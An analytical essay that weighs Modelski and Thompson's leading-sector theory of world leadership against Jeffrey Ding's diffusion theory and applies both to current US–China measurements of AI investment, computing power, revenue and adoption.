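# Modelski and Thompson's leading-sector theory and AI as a source of hegemony

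## The leading-sector theory and the long-run statistics behind it

Leading-sector theory, from the field of international relations, seeks to explain why one state after another has become the most powerful in the world. It began in 1978, when George Modelski, a political scientist at the University of Washington, argued that since about 1500 the leadership of the global system has passed from state to state in "long cycles" of roughly a century, each time through a great war. Modelski and William R. Thompson, of Indiana University, later added an economic explanation, in which the leader is the country where the newest and fastest-growing industries first appear, such as cotton textiles around 1780 or motor vehicles around 1910. They call these industries leading sectors and the country that has them the lead economy.

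Many people expect artificial intelligence to be the next leading sector, which would make the race between the United States and China a contest for world leadership. Jeffrey Ding disputes the premise and argues that what counts is how widely a country uses a technology. The inference about AI depends first on whether Modelski and Thompson are right about the past five centuries.

Many scholars call the top state a hegemon. Modelski preferred the term "world leadership", meaning the position of chief keeper of order in the global system, which is much weaker than domination.

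### Modelski's long cycle

In *The Evolution of Global Politics*, Modelski (1995) counts five terms of leadership by four states: Portugal from 1516, the Dutch Republic from 1609, Britain from 1714 and again from 1815, and the United States from 1945. Every cycle has four phases, each lasting about a generation.

In the first phase, agenda-setting (1850–73), the settlement of the last great war weakens. By 1850 France no longer threatened Europe, and other countries were adopting Britain's industrial methods. In the second phase, coalition-building (1873–1914), the Triple Alliance formed around Germany, and France, Russia and Britain formed the Triple Entente. The coalitions fight in the third phase, which Modelski calls "macrodecision" (1914–45). He treats the two world wars and the years between them as a single global war. In the last phase, execution (1945–73), the winner carries out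 its programme while its power is at its height. Modelski compares global war to an election because it is a way, though a crude one, of choosing who leads. He thought a community of democracies could devise a substitute for it.

Modelski names four qualifications for global leadership. A leader needs forces of global reach, which for five centuries has meant an ocean-going navy and may come to mean control of near space. It also needs a lead economy, an open society (or at least one more open than its rivals'), and a response to problems that other states also care about. Modelski holds that all four are necessary and together sufficient, so a lead economy alone does not make a state the leader. Size alone is not enough either, because a large but stagnant economy cannot pay for worldwide commitments. In his scheme, the typical challenger has a big economy, a big army and a closed society,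 and it fails to become the leader.

### From new industries to world leadership

The economic engine runs on Kondratieff waves, or K-waves: rises and falls in growth lasting 40 to 60 years, which the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff made known in the 1920s. Modelski and Thompson (1996), in *Leading Sectors and World Powers*, argue that these waves come in pairs, and that each pair matches one long cycle. Thompson, in *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena*, reprints their list of nineteen. It starts in Song China in 930, with printing and paper, and gives two waves each to the Northern Song, the Southern Song, Genoa and Venice before it reaches Portugal. Most students of K-waves look only at the past two centuries. The nineteenth wave, in information technology, has high-growth years from 2000 to 2030. The ten before it are these:

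| Leader | First wave (high-growth years) | Global war | Second wave (high-growth years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Guinea gold (1460–94) | 1494–1516 | Indian pepper (1516–40) |
| Dutch Republic | Baltic and Atlantic trade (1560–80) | 1580–1609 | Eastern trade (1609–40) |
| Britain, first term | Asian and American trade (1660–88) | 1688–1713 | Asian and American trade (1713–40) |
| Britain, second term | Cotton, iron (1763–92) | 1792–1815 | Railways, steam (1815–50) |
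| United States | Steel, chemicals, electrics (1873–1914) | 1914–45 | Motor vehicles, aviation, electronics (1945–73) |

The economic phases begin and end in the same years as the political ones. Economic output does not change so neatly when wars are declared or peace is made, so the match must come from how Modelski and Thompson drew the scheme. The table is therefore a statement of the theory rather than evidence for it.

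In the theory, radical innovations come in bursts, and in each burst one country gets most of them first. Its firms have no competitors for a while, so they earn monopoly profits, and the new industries raise growth in the rest of the economy. Rasler and Thompson describe what happens next in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*. The profits pay for a navy, which the country needs because its trade crosses oceans. Meanwhile, the old leader is losing ground, and global power is spreading among several states. If a land power is trying to dominate Europe at the same time, as Spain, France and Germany did in turn, the contests for Europe and for global leadership can merge into a global war.

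In these wars the challenger, a land power, has tended to face a sea power to the west and another land power to the east, and no challenger has won. Leadership can still pass from one member of the winning coalition to another. Britain entered the wars against Louis XIV as the junior partner of the Dutch and came out as the senior one, and the United States overtook Britain in the same way between 1914 and 1945.

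Victory then sets up the second wave. Allies and enemies come out of the war exhausted, while the winner has kept its industry working at a high level and has great influence over the rules of trade and finance, as the United States had with the International Monetary Fund. But other countries also catch up during this period, as technology spreads abroad and the once-new industries reach diminishing returns. Firms invested in the old industries have good reasons to stay in them until it is too late to lead in the next ones. Robert Gilpin and Paul Kennedy attribute decline mainly to the burden of armies and overseas commitments. Rasler and Thompson instead think that leaders become overcommitted because they are already declining.

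Goldstein (1988), in the chapter *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, asked why there should be two waves rather than one or three, and found no answer in an earlier version of the theory. By 1984 both Modelski and Thompson had loosened the tie between the economic waves and the cycle of leadership. The 1996 version gives a better answer. The first wave raises one country's position and unsettles the others, a war decides which country will lead, and the second wave builds on the victory. This explains why a war would fall between two waves. It doesn't explain why a country's lead should end after the second wave, and Britain's lasted through four.

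The American pair fits the theory in some respects but leaves questions open. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* (Thompson 2014) gives the historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of shares of world manufacturing. Between 1880 and 1913, the years of steel, chemicals and electrics, the American share rose from 14.7 to 32 percent and the British share fell from 22.9 to 13.6 percent. Yet the United States did not become the leader then. It declined the role after the First World War, and it passed Britain in naval strength only in 1941, according to figures that Goldstein reproduces. Its political lead came a generation or more after its industrial lead, which is roughly what one would expect if a lead economy is only one of four requirements.

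Motor vehicles fit the theory less well because the United States had a near-monopoly before the war began. *Long waves, technological innovation, and relative decline* (Thompson, 1990) reports that the country was making at least 95 percent of the world's output by 1914 and that its share stayed above half until 1958. Victory may have helped American carmakers, but it did not give them their lead. The slow decline in their share after the war does look like the catch-up that the theory describes.

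### What the statistics show

Many economists do not believe that K-waves exist, as Thompson acknowledges. Those who do believe in them disagree about their causes, which countries have them, and almost every date.

Goldstein ran one of the larger tests, checking whether national and world production grew faster in the supposed upswings than in the downswings, and averaged the results across the series. Thompson, who doubted that such different series should be averaged together, counted the individual phases instead. The dates of the upswings and downswings gave the wrong direction in 14 of 34 cases. When Goldstein allowed for a lag, they were wrong in 10 of 37, and only one series, American national product, had no errors.

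Coin flips would do at least as well as the first result about one time in five. The second result is clearly better than guessing, but the lag gives the waves an extra chance to fit, and the series overlap because British output is part of world output. Adding the lag also raised the number of errors for British national product from zero to three.

Thompson thought people had been measuring the wrong thing. If new industries drive the waves, researchers should measure new industries in the leading country. His 1990 article therefore presents a series of growth rates in leading-sector production from 1760 to 1985, paying particular attention to the rise and relative decline of the lead economy. The peaks and troughs closely match the wave dates that Joseph Schumpeter, Simon Kuznets and J. J. van Duijn had proposed. This is the best statistical support for the waves themselves, but it covers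 only about four waves and two leading countries. Also, an industry qualifies as a leading sector by growing fast, so some surges in the series result from how the industries were chosen. Thompson left out jet airframes because their erratic growth rates distorted the averages, which was reasonable, but he made that decision after seeing the numbers.

The naval evidence goes back further. In this research, a state needs at least 10 percent of the world's ocean-going naval strength and some activity beyond its own region to count as a global power. It needs about half of the world's naval strength to count as the world power, and only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have reached that share. The measure of strength changes with the technology, from armed sailing ships to ships of the line, then battleships, and finally carriers, submarines and warheads.

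Modelski writes that the leader held 50 percent or more in every execution phase. The yearly figures in Goldstein's chapter only partly support this. Portugal was above half from 1502 to 1544, but Britain in its first term was above half only from 1719 to 1723, and averaged 47 percent between 1714 and 1750. Thompson himself found in 1984 that changes in naval concentration did not correlate with the long wave, which was awkward for a theory in which waves of innovation pay for fleets.

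Later work found the link by measuring leading sectors directly. Rasler and Thompson describe tests of "Granger causality", which check whether the past values of one series improve a forecast of another beyond what the other's own past values provide. In British and American data for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, growth in leading sectors came before dominance of those sectors, and before a naval lead that lasted somewhat longer. A later analysis with several variables largely confirmed this. However, the tests cover the two countries' own warfare and military preparations, not global war as such. They also include only one handover of leadership, from Britain to the United States.

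Thompson (2012), in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, summarizes tests he and Rafael Reuveny published in 2001 and 2004 on whether innovation in the lead economy drives growth elsewhere. They found that the leader's leading sectors raised its national growth, and that both raised world growth. World growth in turn lowered the leader's own growth, which eroded its advantage.

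Reuveny and Thompson (2008), in *Uneven Economic Growth and the World Economy's North–South Stratification*, examined the question further using yearly data for 1870–2000 on 56 countries, which account for over 90 percent of world output. They put a country in the rich "North" if its income per head was more than a quarter of the highest in the world, and in the "South" otherwise. They treated the leader, Britain until 1914 and the United States afterwards, separately from both groups. They then regressed growth in each group on the leader's growth in leading sectors, its share of output in those sectors, its overall growth, and its share of naval power.

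Faster growth in the leader's leading sectors was associated with faster growth in the North, but only at the 10 percent level on a one-tailed test, which is a lenient standard. It had no detectable effect in the South, where a bigger leading-sector monopoly was associated with slower growth. Naval power had by far the most statistically significant result, an association with faster growth in both blocs at the 1 percent level. The study therefore gives more support to the claim that a strong leader provides useful order than to the claim about innovation.

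The North–South comparison is also inconclusive. The estimated effects of leading-sector growth are 0.019 for the North and 0.006 for the South, and the gap is about the size of the standard error on each estimate. Roughly a fifth of the underlying country data are interpolated. Reuveny and Thompson also treat "general purpose technologies", such as electricity, as another name for leading sectors, but Ding rejects the idea that the two are the same.

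### Objections and replies

Rasler and Thompson list Richard Rosecrance and Joseph Nye among the scholars who have published substantive criticisms of the long cycle. The economists Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak wrote a critical appraisal of long waves in 1983. One problem is that Modelski's dates give only four gaps between terms of leadership, of 93, 105, 101 and 130 years, which are too few to establish a period. Rasler and Thompson reply that no one really argues for strict periodicity. In that case, Modelski's tentative future dates are extrapolations, and the theory has to be judged on its mechanism.

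Hindsight is a more serious problem, because scholars chose the leading sectors knowing which countries had won. Thompson answers that other historians, including Walt Rostow and David Landes, single out the same industries. Reuveny and Thompson add that, for the years after 1973, they had to pick information industries without knowing the outcome. The second answer is better, because agreement among historians who all know the outcome doesn't help identify the next leading sector early.

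The dating has also changed. Goldstein reports that in 1981 Modelski marked 1874–1913 as a downswing, 1913–46 as an upswing and 1946–73 as a downswing. The later list reverses all three. The change is defensible, because the first version seems to have followed price inflation and the second follows output. But the leaders and wars stayed the same when the upswings and downswings were reversed, so the scheme depends little on the economic data.

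Portugal is a difficult case for the theory because it was never the richest state in Europe. Immanuel Wallerstein, who had his own theory of hegemony, at first identified Habsburg Spain as the leading power of the sixteenth century. Modelski partly resolves the difficulty by judging leadership by new industries rather than total output. Thompson adds that Portugal and the United States each led their era in the economic innovation that mattered for trade between regions, but that they need not be equated, since the American lead in 1945 was far greater. This works as a definition, but it makes "world leadership" in 1516 a much smaller advantage than the one people have in mind when they talk about AI.

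The theory has a thin record of prediction. Around the end of the 1990s, Rasler and Thompson judged that American and Japanese firms were well ahead in information systems, and thought China might bid for regional dominance some decades later. They deny that their model is deterministic and say only that the future will mix continuity with change. Thompson later suggested that some waves may be weaker than others, so apparent American decline might instead reflect a weak cluster of technologies. That may be true, but each such allowance makes it harder to say what evidence would count against the theory.

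### Energy, and the doubt about a single leader

Thompson's revision of the theory goes further than most of the critics do. *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena* distinguishes leads in commerce, technology and energy. New machines reach a mass market only if cheap energy is available to make and run them, as petroleum was for the car. The leaders that had the greatest impact held all three leads. They were the Dutch with peat and wind, Britain in its second term with coal, and the United States with electricity and petroleum.

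Under the same classification, Portugal and first-term Britain had no general technological lead. They had only a strong position in trade and, in Portugal's case, a maritime lead within Europe. Two of the five modern terms of leadership therefore lacked the supposed driver of the whole sequence. The theory looks much stronger as an account of the industrial age than as a law covering five hundred years, let alone a thousand.

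The revision also changes the outlook. Thompson expects no full move away from carbon fuels until late in the twenty-first century, so if a new leader needs a new source of cheap energy, a succession before then becomes less likely. He also doubts that there will always be a single lead economy. Several could coexist, each with its own series of new industries, and their waves would not necessarily coincide. The wave of 40 to 60 years might then give way to technologies rising and declining at irregular intervals, which he notes is roughly what orthodox economists have always believed.

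## Ding's rival theory and the evidence of three industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tests the leading-sector theory on the industrial age, where it looks strongest. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained most from new technologies by using them widely, whether or not they invented them or dominated the industries that made them. On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a research institute in Brussels, he said he had studied the history of three industrial revolutions for lessons about competition in AI and found that the evidence pointed away from the standard account.

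Ding's subject is narrower than Modelski's. He wants to explain economic power transitions, meaning changes in which great power leads in productivity. The usual measure is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

### Why the gains come late

In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that keeps improving, has uses in most industries and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and its history in factories shows why the results take so long. Around 1900, many owners who electrified replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order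 of the work. This rearrangement required new buildings, new equipment and people who knew how to plan them, so American industry did not get most of the benefit until the 1920s.

Ding builds his theory on this slow diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms and industries. He contrasts it with the leading-sector theory on four points:

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
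|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, soon after the breakthrough | Late, after decades of adoption |
| What gives the advantage | A near-monopoly on innovation in new industries | Faster adoption across the whole economy |
| Where growth occurs | In a few industries, with some spillover | In many industries at once |
| Which institutions matter | Those that produce top scientists and inventors | Those that produce large numbers of competent engineers |

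Ding calls the institutions in the last cell "skill infrastructure". These are the education, training and standard-setting bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. He told the China Leadership Monitor in an interview that, besides filling vacancies, they help the makers of a technology and the firms that use it share information, so that each side can adjust to the other.

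The wait may be getting shorter. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo examined 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that adoption lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. But a technology can arrive in a country long before firms reorganise their work around it, and with electric motors the reorganising was the slow part.

### The method

In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the Oxford thesis from which the book grew, Ding (2021) derived each theory's predictions for each industrial revolution and checked them against the historical record. Either theory can explain why Britain and the United States became productivity leaders, so only the timing, the industries and the institutions can show which theory fits better. Japan is a different case because it dominated several new industries but still failed to overtake the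 United States.

In each case Ding considers two other explanations. One is that foreign threats push states to adopt new technology. The other, known as "varieties of capitalism", is that a country's arrangements for finance, labour and training suit some kinds of innovation better than others.

Ding has only three cases, and he chose the decisive technology in each one knowing which country had won. Modelski and Thompson's work has the same weakness.

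### How the United States overtook Britain

Output per worker in the United States rose from about 90 percent of the British level around 1870 to nearly 120 percent around 1910, according to the economic historian Stephen Broadberry. The United States took the productivity lead even though Germany might have seemed the likelier leader judging by new industries alone. Germany led the world in academic chemistry, and its firms came to make over 85 percent of the world's dyes, which were among the most science-intensive products of the time.

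Ding's explanation is machine tools, which cut and shape metal. They could make parts so uniform that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit. The historian Nathan Rosenberg, one of Ding's main sources, traced how milling machines and turret lathes spread from gun makers to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. These industries made different products but had similar problems working metal, so a solution found in one was useful in the next. By 1907, American industry used machinery more than twice as intensively as British or German industry.

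The gains were also widely spread. Economists sometimes credit the growth of this period to "great inventions" such as electricity, chemicals and the internal combustion engine. In the figures Ding uses, these accounted for only 29 percent of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1909. Electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, came too late to explain the overtaking, so his argument relies heavily on machine tools.

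Engineering skills followed a similar pattern. The United States had 6 engineering schools in 1862, when Congress began granting states land to fund colleges of agriculture and "mechanic arts". By 1917 it had 126, more than six times as many per head. Most of their graduates were ordinary mechanical engineers who could set up and adapt machinery, and few did original science. Technical societies helped by agreeing on standards. For example, after William Sellers proposed a uniform screw thread in 1864, bolts from one workshop increasingly fit nuts from another. Germany's deeper scientific education did not give it the lead in productivity across the economy.

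Ding has a good case that growth did not come mainly from a few industries, but a weaker one that it came from machine tools. If the great inventions accounted for 29 percent of growth, the other 71 percent could have had many causes. Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer estimated American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941 and found that it was broadly based, as Ding would expect. But they rejected the idea that it spread from one dominant technology such as electricity.

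Broadberry's findings are a harder problem for Ding's theory. He found that American manufacturing was already about twice as productive per worker as British manufacturing around 1870, and that the ratio was much the same forty years later. The United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and by improving its relative position in services. Machine tools may have contributed indirectly, since factory-made reapers freed farm workers for other jobs, but this is a less direct route than the one Ding describes. The findings are at least as much of a problem for an explanation based on steel and chemicals.

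It is also hard to tell whether the engineering schools were a cause or an effect of industrial success. A country with booming workshops will found such schools because employers want engineers, and some of the 126 opened after the United States had already taken the lead.

### Britain and Japan

Ding contrasts iron machinery with cotton textiles in Britain between 1780 and 1840. Cotton is the classic leading sector, and inventors had produced the spinning jenny and the water frame by 1769. But *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, points out that productivity and industrial output did not begin to rise steeply until decades later. Ding attributes the rise to the gradual mechanisation of many trades, which depended on cheap iron and on mechanics who could work it. Many of these mechanics trained outside elite schools, including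 at mechanics' institutes that held evening lectures.

The delay is the strongest part of this case. Crafts found a similar delay for steam power, which contributed little to British growth before 1830. Historians disagree more about how broad the growth was. Crafts and Knick Harley concluded that rapid improvement was confined to a few industries, including cotton. Peter Temin replied in 1997 that Britain went on exporting many other manufactured goods, which would have been difficult if the industries making them had not improved. If Crafts and Harley are right, early British growth looks more like the leading-sector pattern than Ding allows.

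Japan did not rise as the leading-sector theory would have predicted. Its output in the new industries grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990, and its firms excelled in consumer electronics and semiconductors, but its growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.4 percent a year in 1983–91 to 0.2 percent in 1991–2000. Ding argues that Japan made computers and components very well but was slower to use computers, especially in services. The United States trained far more software engineers and computer scientists, and the gap in computer use widened during the 1990s.

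Slow adoption of computers can explain why Japan missed the United States' acceleration in the late 1990s. It does not easily explain why Japan's growth fell by more than two percentage points, since a country that adopts computers slowly should still gain from them, only more slowly, and keep the growth it already had. Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott, the economists who estimated the fall, suspected that government support for inefficient firms caused it.

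A defender of the leading-sector theory could also say that Japan led in the wrong industries. By the 1990s, two American companies' products, Intel's processors and Microsoft's operating system, set the standards for personal computers. Ding considers this reply in his thesis. It may be correct, but it saves the theory only by deciding afterwards which industries counted as leading.

The political scientist David Kang raises a third objection in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a set of reviews by Drezner, Wei and colleagues in the journal *Asia Policy*, with replies from Ding. Kang argues that Japan was too small to match the American economy. By his figures, it had about a third of the American population, so it would have needed three times the American income per head. He thinks Japan's later stagnation, with growth of 0.97 percent a year from 1990 to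 2019, had more to do with politics and a reluctance to reform than with diffusion.

Ding replies that he is interested in differences in productivity, and that Japan had about half the American population. He adds that in the early 1990s Japan's income per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent. These figures cannot come from the same measure, because half the people at 85 percent of the income per head would produce about 43 percent of the output. The 71 percent evidently reflects market exchange rates when the yen was very strong, and it makes Japan's challenge look bigger than it was. A smaller country can lead in productivity, as Ding says, but Kang is right that this would not have made Japan the strongest state.

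Japan did not become the leading world power, and Modelski would not have expected it to, because it had no navy of global reach. Japan's failure counts against the idea that dominating new industries brings economic leadership, but much less against the long cycle as a whole.

### The test across countries

In the book's sixth chapter, Ding looks beyond the great powers to a larger group of countries and finds that those with better institutions for training software engineers also put computers to wider use. In the *Asia Policy* roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen value this comparison as a check on whether the theory applies outside the few countries in the case studies.

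It tests only the link from skills to adoption. The later steps, from adoption to faster productivity growth and then to a change of leader, still depend on the historical cases. Countries where firms already use many computers also have more reason to train software engineers, so the correlation does not show which came first.

### Recognising the technology in time

Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, once summed up the leading-sector view in a line that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes. Ding has persuaded him that scholars have concentrated too much on leading sectors, but he thinks the new theory works only in retrospect. He argues that the distinction between the two theories is of little use unless people can identify a general-purpose technology in advance.

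Economic historians have had similar doubts about the concept of general-purpose technologies. Alexander Field doubted in a 2008 paper that economic history needs it. In a 2005 book, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 such technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, including ways of organising work such as the factory system and lean production. With a definition this broad, a historian can nearly always find a suitable technology spreading at the right moment. Ding considered iron, steam and the factory system as candidates for the first industrial revolution.

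Ding answers that forecasts need not be perfect, and cites Sergio Petralia's method of counting how many different classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. In the China Leadership Monitor he also points to research on job advertisements, in which machine learning looked more like a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain did. Such measures improve on hindsight, but their results do not always match the textbooks. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined citations to patents from the 1920s and found that later inventors drew on electrical patents less broadly than on others.

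### Institutions and politics

Wei and Solingen's main complaint is that Ding does not specify in advance which institutions will work. Ding accepts this. He says the function of spreading engineering knowledge has stayed the same, but its form has changed too much for him to specify, from evening lectures for mechanics to university degrees in computer science. This risks circularity, because one can always call a training system effective after the technology has spread. Counting engineering schools and the test across countries both avoid this problem because they measure skills separately from the outcome.

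Drezner also finds the theory devoid of politics. Adopting a technology creates losers as well as winners, yet the book contains few choices or trade-offs for governments. If the benefits take decades to arrive, he doubts that any politician has a reason to pursue them. Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes obstruct diffusion on purpose, citing the efforts of the Trump administration and Congress against renewable energy.

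In his reply, Ding suggests a partial political explanation for why governments favour the policies he considers less effective. The benefits of diffusion are spread over many firms and workers, whereas help for a leading sector goes to a small group that knows what it stands to gain. He also suggests that decentralised science and technology systems may respond better to new demands for engineering skills, but leaves the idea for further research. As for the long wait, he cites the workforce programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as evidence that governments can sometimes invest for the long term.

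Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that it could drive its own diffusion, a question Ding leaves unanswered. If AI systems could do the engineering needed to apply AI, a large supply of human engineers would matter less, and the history of machine tools would be a poor guide to AI.

### How far the theories conflict

Iron, steam, electricity and computers appear in both theories. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of general-purpose technologies also includes railways, motor vehicles and aircraft, all of which Modelski and Thompson treat as leading sectors. Thompson used a few industries as indicators of wider clusters of innovation, not as the only industries that mattered. These clusters are close to what Ding means by a general-purpose technology and its complements.

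The contrast in timing is also less sharp than it appears in the table. In Ding's version of the leading-sector theory, gains arrive soon after a breakthrough. But in Modelski and Thompson's own scheme, the United States began its first wave of new industries in 1873 and became the world leader only in 1945.

Ding grants that both mechanisms can operate at once. A country that dominates a new industry may find it easier to spread the technology at home because it already has the suppliers and expertise. The theories' predictions differ when a country is better at making a technology than at using it, or the reverse. Germany before 1914 and Japan in the 1980s are the clearest examples, and Ding's argument is stronger in both cases, even if his own explanation of what happened instead is incomplete. The theories also have different implications for a government deciding whether to fund a few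 outstanding laboratories or thousands of ordinary engineering degrees.

The two theories hardly compete on war and world order. The United States passed Britain in productivity by about 1910 but did not replace it as world leader until after two world wars. Modelski and Thompson try to explain that interval, while Ding does not. One could accept his account of how an economy comes to lead and still keep Modelski's other three requirements for world leadership.

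Ding deals with military power separately in "Engines of Power" (2023), written with Allan Dafoe. They use a study of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly and after a long delay, partly through their effects on civilian productivity. In their account, militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology gain the advantage. This links productivity to military strength but does not explain why a state would use that strength to keep order in the world.

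## What current measurements of AI in the United States and China show

Scholars could study cotton and machine tools after the outcome was known, but they have to measure AI while the outcome is still open. The relevant measure is each country's share of the new industry under the leading-sector theory, and how widely firms and workers use the technology under Ding's theory. The United States is far ahead of China by most measures of the industry. Its lead in use is smaller and depends on the survey.

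### Who has the industry

Investors put $344.7 billion into private AI companies in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Companies in the United States received $285.9 billion, or 83 percent of the total. China came second with $12.4 billion. In generative AI, which produces text, images and code, the American share was 96 percent.

These shares exaggerate the American lead. A single $40 billion investment in OpenAI made up about a seventh of the American total, and only 56 percent of the companies that received their first funding that year were American. Private investment also excludes government money. Chinese state-backed "guidance funds" put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. With all of that added to its private investment since 2013, China's total is about 42 percent of American private investment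 for those years. Including American government contracts and grants for AI changes the comparison little, since Stanford HAI puts them at $20.4 billion for 2013–24. The longer-run American lead is therefore between two and three to one, compared with 23 to one in 2025. None of these figures includes what Google or Alibaba spends on data centres out of its own earnings.

The gap in computing power is also large. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, although their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the total. The American lead in chips is mainly in design. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

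Modelski and Thompson measured production, and sales are closer to that than investment is. Around the start of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion. The latest figure for Zhipu, a Beijing company also called Z.ai, was $53 million. These estimates, which Stanford HAI treats as rough, omit Alibaba and ByteDance, which sell AI as part of much larger businesses.

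In the theory, the leader's profits pay for its navy, so even a near-monopoly on sales would not be enough if those sales were unprofitable. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, more than its revenue of roughly $13 billion. Nvidia is very profitable, but most AI model companies have yet to show that they can be. Innovators have historically kept only about 3 percent of the total gains from major technologies, according to an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus cited by Stanford HAI.

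Competition from China makes large profits less likely. Quartz's summary of Stanford's AI Index lists 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The American lead has shrunk, but it is uncertain by how much because the two figures are in different units.

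Many of the Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. According to a joint report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This comparison gives an idea of the lag in cyberattack capability, but the lag may be longer in other areas.

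American companies may dominate AI by revenue for some time, but it is hard to see how they could earn monopoly profits for decades if foreign rivals keep giving away models that are nearly as good. American carmakers faced no such competition when they held most of the world market.

### The diffusion deficit

Ding (2024) thinks these comparisons measure the wrong thing. His paper, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, separates a country's capacity to produce new technology from its capacity to spread it. He counts patents, scientific papers and research spending as measures of innovation capacity, and access to information technology, its use, and collaboration between universities and firms as measures of diffusion capacity. He sorted the indicators of the Global Innovation Index, which ranks about 130 countries, into these two groups and averaged China's rankings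 in each. China averaged about 14th for innovation and about 47th for diffusion, a gap he calls a diffusion deficit.

He uses two historical comparisons to argue that the gap matters. Anyone counting scientific achievements would have underrated the United States in the late nineteenth century and overrated the Soviet Union in the 1960s. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists and spent heavily on research, but its factories were slow to adopt the results.

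Ding's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) adds that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and important industrial software. Ding (2023) also told a congressional commission that more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over double the Chinese rate. That comparison is directly relevant to AI because most firms rent their AI through the cloud, but it is now eight years old. He added that measures of innovation may deserve priority for some purposes, such as judging a country's scientific prestige.

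Part of the deficit comes from how the index is built. It looks at a country's three best universities and its biggest corporate research spenders without adjusting for population, which favours large countries, but it measures internet access and use per head, which favours rich ones. China is large and middle-income, so it would show some deficit even if its firms adopted technology as quickly as firms in other countries at its income level. The low rate of use is still a disadvantage, because productivity depends on how many firms use a technology. But it may reflect income more than weak institutions, in which case use should rise as China gets richer, and the Soviet comparison would be misleading.

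Ding's book applies the same distinction to AI skills. He counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, a low bar meant to show where students can get sound training. In 2020–21, the United States had 159 such universities and China had 29. This helps explain why, as The Wire China summarises the book, the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. But the measure is odd for a theory about ordinary engineers, because a teacher who has never published at a top conference can still train a competent programmer.

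### Who uses AI

Estimates of AI adoption vary enormously, mostly because researchers ask different questions.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using AI in at least one business function (McKinsey survey, 2025) | 90% (North America) | 88% (including Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan) |
| People using AI, as estimated by Microsoft (second half of 2025) | 28.3% | Below 26.5% |
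| People who say they use generative AI (separate national surveys) | 56% of adults (early 2026) | 42.8% of the population (December 2025) |

The first two rows and the American figure in the third come from Stanford HAI's compilation. The last Chinese figure is from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body. The United States is ahead in every row, but comparing China's 42.8 percent with Microsoft's 28.3 percent for the United States puts China ahead. Microsoft's estimates are probably less reliable for China because they are based largely on data from its own products.

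McKinsey's figures are a poor measure of how much a business depends on AI, because an organisation counts as a user even if only one team uses a chatbot. In autumn 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms a narrower question, whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and only about one in ten said yes. The share nearly doubled when the bureau widened the question to any business function. In mid-2026, Federal Reserve economists still found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). McKinsey also surveyed organisations worldwide about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In almost every business function, under a tenth of organisations had scaled them up in 2025.

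The evidence is less favourable to the United States than Ding's book suggests. China's figure in the McKinsey survey rose by 13 points in a year, compared with 8 for North America. Microsoft ranks the United States only 24th in the world for AI use, although richer countries generally use AI more. An economy that was unusually good at spreading technology should probably do better than its income predicts, but the American economy does worse. However, these figures are for individuals, and Ding's theory is about firms and engineers.

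China's government has made diffusion an official goal. In August 2025, the State Council announced "AI Plus", a plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan aims for a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and over 90 percent by 2030. It doesn't define this rate, so it will be easy for the government to claim that it met the targets. The number of people using generative AI in China rose from 249 million at the end of 2024 to 602 million a year later. The plan can explain little of this increase, because it was only four months old by then and free chatbots such as DeepSeek had already spread widely.

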